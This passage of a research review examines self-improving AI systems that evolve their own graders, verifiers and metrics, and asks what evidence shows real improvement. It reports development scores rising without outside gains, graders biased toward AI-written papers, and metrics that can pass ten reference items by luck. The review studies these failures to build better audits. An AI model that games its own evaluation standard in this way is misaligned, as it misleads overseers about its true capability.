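For the audit, Iacob and colleagues divide their data into three parts. The editing agent sees results from the first part, results on the second determine which agents and reviewers are kept, and the researchers use the third only after the search ends. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, the best coding agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with fixed evaluation. But the evolving code reviewer only supplemented the benchmark's tests, so much of the evaluation still relied on an outside standard.

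Papers and proofs have no such tests. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best writer from the Red Queen search and 21.8% of those by the writer from the fixed-grader search. The gap is nearly as large without the system's own reviewer, which was one of the four, at 43.7% and 25.7%. Acceptance rates for the second writer's papers ranged from 1% to 64% depending on the reviewer, so the absolute figures mean little, but all four reviewers preferred the first writer. No human reviewed any of the papers, so the audit can't rule out a weakness that all the AI reviewers share.

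The result for proofs is weaker. The best proof-writing agent averaged 4.33 marks out of seven, ahead of 4.07 for a human-designed program for Olympiad problems. Without the system's own grader on the panel, the agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed program 4.08. Each comparison in coding, papers and proofs also used a single run of each method.

### Correcting a bias without labels

The reviewer from the fixed-grader search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The Red Queen system tries to correct this kind of bias. Whenever a new reviewer replaces the old one, the system collects the AI-written papers that the old one accepted, and from then on it also rewards reviewers for rejecting those papers.

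The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the papers in the reference data and 29–31% of the AI-written ones. It agreed with the reference decisions 80% of the time, less often than the more lenient reviewer did. Iacob and colleagues describe it as equally strict on human and AI work.

Equal acceptance rates are correct only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody established that they are. Half of the reference papers had been good enough for acceptance. If the AI-written papers were much worse than the reference papers, accepting 30% of them may still be too generous, and if they were better, the new reviewer is unfair to them. The instruction to reject these papers came from the procedure, not from anyone who had judged them. This part of the standard therefore changed without an anchor, although the system's other changes had one.

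### Ten reference items

Many applications start without a reliable metric. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to evolve one. Their system has a collection of small detectors, each for one kind of flaw in an agent's output. An evolutionary search combines the detectors into a metric, favouring combinations that agree with ten reference items and also taking account of consensus on unlabelled outputs. The agent's skills evolve alongside the metric.

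Testing a metric on ten items can show that it is bad, but a large search can easily find a bad metric that passes by luck. Suppose each item requires an accept-or-reject decision. A metric that is equally likely to accept or reject each item, regardless of the right answer, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. If a search tries 1,000 such metrics independently, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

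A second reference set, which the loop never reads, is therefore the more important part of the design. If researchers test only the winning metric on ten new items, a metric that guesses again has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. This audit can expose a bad metric, but it can't stop the loop from adopting one, because the loop never receives the result. If it did, the second set would gradually become part of the search as well.

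*Who Grades the Grader?* also stresses that people can inspect the finished metric, unlike the judgement of a large model. That could help with faults that don't appear in the reference items. For instance, someone might notice that no detector looks for invented citations, even if none of the ten items contains one.

### Learning to mark from worked solutions

A student who can't find the mistake in a proof may spot it when comparing the proof with a correct one. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses this difference to train a verifier, a model that judges a solution and explains what is wrong with it.

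They give the same model two roles. As a teacher, it sees a problem, an attempted solution and a correct reference solution. As a student, it sees only the problem and the attempt. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}},$$

where the first term penalises the student for giving different feedback from the teacher, the second penalises wrong verdicts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The student writes its own feedback during training and learns from the teacher's assessment of it. When it later marks new problems, it has no reference solutions.

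So the verifier changes, while the reference solutions and correct answers stay fixed. The name "self-trained" is fair in that no person or stronger model comments on the feedback, but the method still needs outside evidence. It also has no test for deciding whether to install the new verifier. Only the audit on new problems could have shown that the new verifier was no better.

Wu and Raghunathan built that audit from problems that Qwen3-8B rarely or never solved on the first attempt, after removing any that closely resembled a training problem. The model then had up to 20 rounds to revise each solution using a verifier's feedback. When the verifier was untrained, its scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat. On the hard maths problems, the final success rate was 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On the hardest science questions, the rates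 were 2.1% and 21.0%, respectively.

In the same audit, training a verifier only on correct verdicts helped a little, and training it to copy examples of the teacher's feedback didn't help at all. These weaker results make the positive result more convincing, because the audit could evidently have produced a negative one.

A further experiment trained the solver as well, with a frozen verifier giving it feedback. In every version, the solver earned a reward only when its final answer matched the correct one:

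| How the solver trained | Success at first attempt | Success after 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on correct answers | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| With feedback from itself and no worked solutions | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With feedback from the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

After 20 rounds, training without worked solutions achieved about 70% of the total gain. Correct final answers are much easier to obtain than worked solutions, so this suggests that a system can get most of the improvement from fairly limited outside information. But every version used final answers. Wu and Raghunathan also ran only one cycle of training the verifier and then the solver, so they haven't shown that a better solver leads to a better verifier.

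### A record score with no gain outside

Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, report a system that found a fault in the score it was using. The system spent several weeks post-training a 30-billion-parameter model for a public logical-puzzle competition run by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Post-training shapes a model's skills after it has learned from general text.

In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same human-checked code. One repeated the baseline to measure noise, and the others tried different changes. Another agent then compared the results and rewrote the search policy for the next round, but it couldn't alter a set of rules that Shi and colleagues call the constitution.

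At first the agents tried to raise a development score that the system computed itself. They concentrated on equation puzzles, where performance was weakest, and raised the score on these from a long-standing ceiling of about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall development score reached a record 0.93–0.94, but the models' scores on the competition's public leaderboard stayed at 0.84–0.85.

In response, the system revised its policy and began to request changes that might lower the development score but raise the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing puzzle types that were too common in the training data. The final model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000.

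This is the clearest case here of a check that rejected a standard already in use. Shi and colleagues treat it as a discovery because the system changed what counted as evidence. They are partly right, since nobody told the system that the gains on equations wouldn't transfer, or how to respond. But the constitution already gave the leaderboard final authority and described a gap between the two scores as a signal to use. The system revised its working standard by following a higher one that people had written and that it couldn't change.

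The final score isn't an independent test either, because the system checked the leaderboard after every round. A rise of one or two hundredths could come partly from choosing whatever happened to score well there. Shi and colleagues also applied the system to models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, with no human results for comparison. For those runs they claim only that the loop worked from end to end, not that the models were competitive.

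### Revising a grader without labels

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove the labelled anchor in *Verify by Doing*. Their system works on one task at a time and revises its instructions for both doing and checking the task, without ever being told whether it passed.

In one example, an agent has to prepare a budget workbook with correct totals. The first evaluator checks only labels and headings. A revised evaluator reads the figures in the cells, so it can detect an omission that the first would miss. The workbook's contents don't depend on the evaluator's judgment, though the evaluator still has to interpret them.

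The system tests each revised evaluator against the old one on the same finished work. A reviewer with fixed instructions compares the two evaluators' reports twice, switching their order, and the new evaluator takes over only if the reviewer prefers its report both times. The task requirements and the rules for accepting changes also stay fixed. Because the same underlying model fills every role, the reviewer may miss whatever both evaluators miss.

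The researchers kept the official scores for an audit:

| Method | Office tasks passed | Banking tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% |
| Full system, with a fixed evaluator | 35.4% | 47.1% |
| Full system, with a changing evaluator | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| A search that sees the official scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

Letting the evaluator change added only 1.6 and 2.4 points, and most of the gain over a single attempt came from other parts of the system. Repeated runs varied by about two points, so these differences aren't strong evidence that the evaluator's standard improved. The search with official scores did another 5.6 and 6.9 points better.

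Lin and colleagues also adapted the Red Queen Gödel Machine to work without its labelled anchor. It passed 33.7% of the office tasks, compared with 31.8% for a search that evolved only the agent, and both passed 41.2% of the banking tasks. This suggests that evolving the graders helps little without an anchor, but the comparison is partly unfair because the original was built for long searches over many tasks, while Lin and colleagues restarted their version for each task and gave it three rounds.

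### Why a rising score can't show a better improver

A better grader might help a system produce better successors, which could then improve the grader again. A good final score isn't enough to show that this happens. Suppose a system gains two points in its first round and six in its tenth. Its improver may have become better, or an earlier round may have added a debugging tool that made the system itself easier to improve.

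Let $g(s,I)$ be the average gain, measured by an audit, when improver $I$ works on system $s$ with a fixed budget. The history shows $g(s_1,I_1)=2$ and $g(s_{10},I_{10})=6$. But to say that the improver has become better is to say that

$$g(s_1,I_{10})-g(s_1,I_1)>0,$$

and the history doesn't contain the first term, because the tenth improver never worked on the first system. Both explanations fit what happened:

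| | First improver | Tenth improver |
|---|---|---|
| First system | Gain of 2 (observed) | 6 if the improver is better, 2 if the system became easier |
| Tenth system | 2 if the improver is better, 6 if the system became easier | Gain of 6 (observed) |

Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove a general version of this. If the system's state completely determines which improver works on it, then even unlimited ordinary runs can't separate the two explanations, because a world in which the choice of improver makes no difference could produce exactly the same histories. The opposite mistake is also possible, since gains may shrink as scores approach a test's maximum even while the improver is getting better.

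In a *swap test*, an early and a later improver each get a copy of the same starting system and the same budget, and researchers audit both results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng excluded a comparison in *Hyperagents* because the later improver had brought its own task-solving agent, so the starting systems weren't identical.

Many studies compare two runs, one in which the improver can change and one in which it stays frozen. This tests whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. But the two runs soon produce different systems to work on, so the comparison doesn't show that the later improver is better than the earlier one at the same job.

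A swap test can also be inconclusive, as the researchers reported for a project called AIDE². An agent that the system had discovered and one that people had designed each served as the improver three times from the same start, and they finished at 0.780 and 0.782.

Showing that gains compound takes more than one swap test, because the later improver's advantage has to grow over several rounds. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes a two-round test for robots. The test checks first whether what the improver learned from earlier repairs makes its next revision better, and then whether the improved improver helps produce its own next improvement. None of the physical studies in that review had isolated such an effect.

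Researchers can use the same design to compare graders. In their audit, Wu and Raghunathan kept the solver fixed and swapped the verifiers to measure each verifier's effect. Lin and colleagues gave their first and revised evaluators the same finished outputs to choose from, and the revised evaluator chose better ones. These comparisons are better evidence about a change of standard than a rising score is, but they don't show that the new grader makes the system better at producing the next grader.

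### What published studies have tested

To find out how often researchers report suitable tests, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract mentioned recursive self-improvement or a close variant. They found 173, of which 114 described a working loop with results. In 90 of those, the researchers called their own system recursively self-improving.

To check the AI assistant's first round of coding, a person coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers. The person and the assistant disagreed on 177 items, and a third reader, who didn't know which answers were whose, sided with the person on 174 of them. The assistant's answers matched the settled answers 81% of the time.

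The two columns below show how much this matters. The checked sample includes a few studies that mention recursive self-improvement only as a motivation, and a later rule change removed one study from the sample.

| What the study reported | 90 self-described studies | 29 studies in the checked sample |
|---|---|---|
| A test at least partly beyond the development tasks | 90% | 83% |
| A test on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% |
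| An audit of two or more runs of the whole loop | 22% | 14% |
| A comparison with equal resources spent another way | 37% | 34% |
| A control with useless or shuffled feedback | 19% | 28% |

The 60% figure is probably too high. Among the 22 studies in the checked sample that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, only 45% used tasks that had played no part in selection, and 14% audited repeated runs. These percentages are also rough because there are so few studies, but in both sets of figures, audits of repeated runs are rarer than clean tests of the final system. Cost is one likely reason, since a repeated run may require training another model from the same starting point.

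Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver. The survey sorted their evidence as follows:

- four ran an early and a later improver from the same start with a matched budget
- three used the same start but didn't say whether the budgets matched
- seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one
- nine made some other comparison
- three reported none.

These counts are more reliable than most of the others because a second coder assessed each of these studies without seeing the first codes. The two sets of codes matched on the type of comparison 81% of the time. Chen, Zhu and Zheng used the second set, then applied the rule about identical starts more strictly.

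Of the 23 studies that made a comparison, 22 found that the proposed method did better. However, researchers may be less likely to publish failures, and many of these comparisons don't test the improver. A system that wasn't tested may still have improved. The survey covers only what papers report, and it missed work that doesn't use the phrase.

In 24 of the 114 studies, audits showed that gains on the development score carried over only partly or not at all. The Mendel Gödel Machine, for example, raised its accuracy on the 60 coding tasks used in its search from 50.8% to 93.2%. On two held-out sets of software problems, it gained 10.0 and 13.3 points, which is useful but less than a third of its gain on the search tasks. Most of the other 90 studies didn't report the paired scores needed to detect such a gap.

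### Certifying a new grader

A system can reduce false improvements by requiring stronger evidence before it accepts a change, but only 17 of the 90 studies used a rule that accounted for noise. REUSE, a certified promotion rule from Sun and colleagues, limits the chance that a loop accepts any false improvement during a run. This limit applies only to improvement as measured by the loop's grader.

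To apply REUSE to changes of grader, researchers could treat the graders as the candidates and the anchor as the test. REUSE would then guarantee that each new grader agrees with the anchor's labels more often than its predecessor, on cases like those in the anchor, but not that the labels are right.

Such a guarantee takes a lot of labels. Suppose the total allowance for error is 5%, each round has eight new graders, and a sign test compares each with the current one by counting only the items on which they differ. In the first round, REUSE allows each comparison a false acceptance rate of

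$$\frac{0.05}{32}\approx0.0016.$$

If two graders are equally good, the chance that the new one beats the current one on all ten items where they differ is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. With only ten reference items, a new grader would have to get all ten right while the current one got all ten wrong to be accepted. If the system accepts no new grader in the first round, the allowance falls to about 0.0005 in the second, and even that result wouldn't be enough. Ten items may help a search find a promising metric, but they aren't enough to certify a series of new ones in this way.

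### How small an anchor can be

None of these systems has validated a standard without an outside reference. *Verify by Doing* comes closest because it revises its evaluator without labels, but any evidence that the evaluator improved comes from official scores that only the researchers saw. Other systems that change their evaluators with no reported outside reference may have good standards that nobody has checked.

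There is a good argument that an anchor can be small, because it only has to choose between standards and doesn't have to teach them. Suppose a system produces $M$ new graders without looking at the anchor. To estimate the accuracy of all of them to within $\eta$, with a chance of error of at most $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n=\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\eta^2}$$

labelled cases. For ten graders, a margin of ten percentage points and a 5% chance of error, that is 300 cases. For 1,000 graders it is 530. A hundred times as many candidates need less than twice as many labels, so a system could invent standards on a large scale while people or experiments supplied only a few hundred answers. By the result for the Red Queen system, a replacement chosen this way could lose at most 20 points of accuracy. Halving that margin would take four times as many labels.

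Experiments provide some support. Shafayat and colleagues needed the correct answers for only 1% of their problems to know when to stop training a model before its accuracy collapsed. In the A-Evolve-Training runs, a single outside score for each model was enough to redirect the search after the development score became misleading.

But the calculation assumes that the graders don't adapt to the anchor and that the anchor resembles the work they will grade. Both assumptions become less accurate as the loop runs. The system keeps and further edits the graders that did well on the anchor's cases, while the agents learn to produce work unlike those cases. As in Zhou's self-play experiment, labels collected before training can then make a grader look much better than it is.

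A few hundred labels are therefore more likely to be enough if they are regularly replaced with labels for the system's latest work. The system could choose when to ask for new labels and do most of the work of designing new graders, but it would still need a source of labels that it can't influence.
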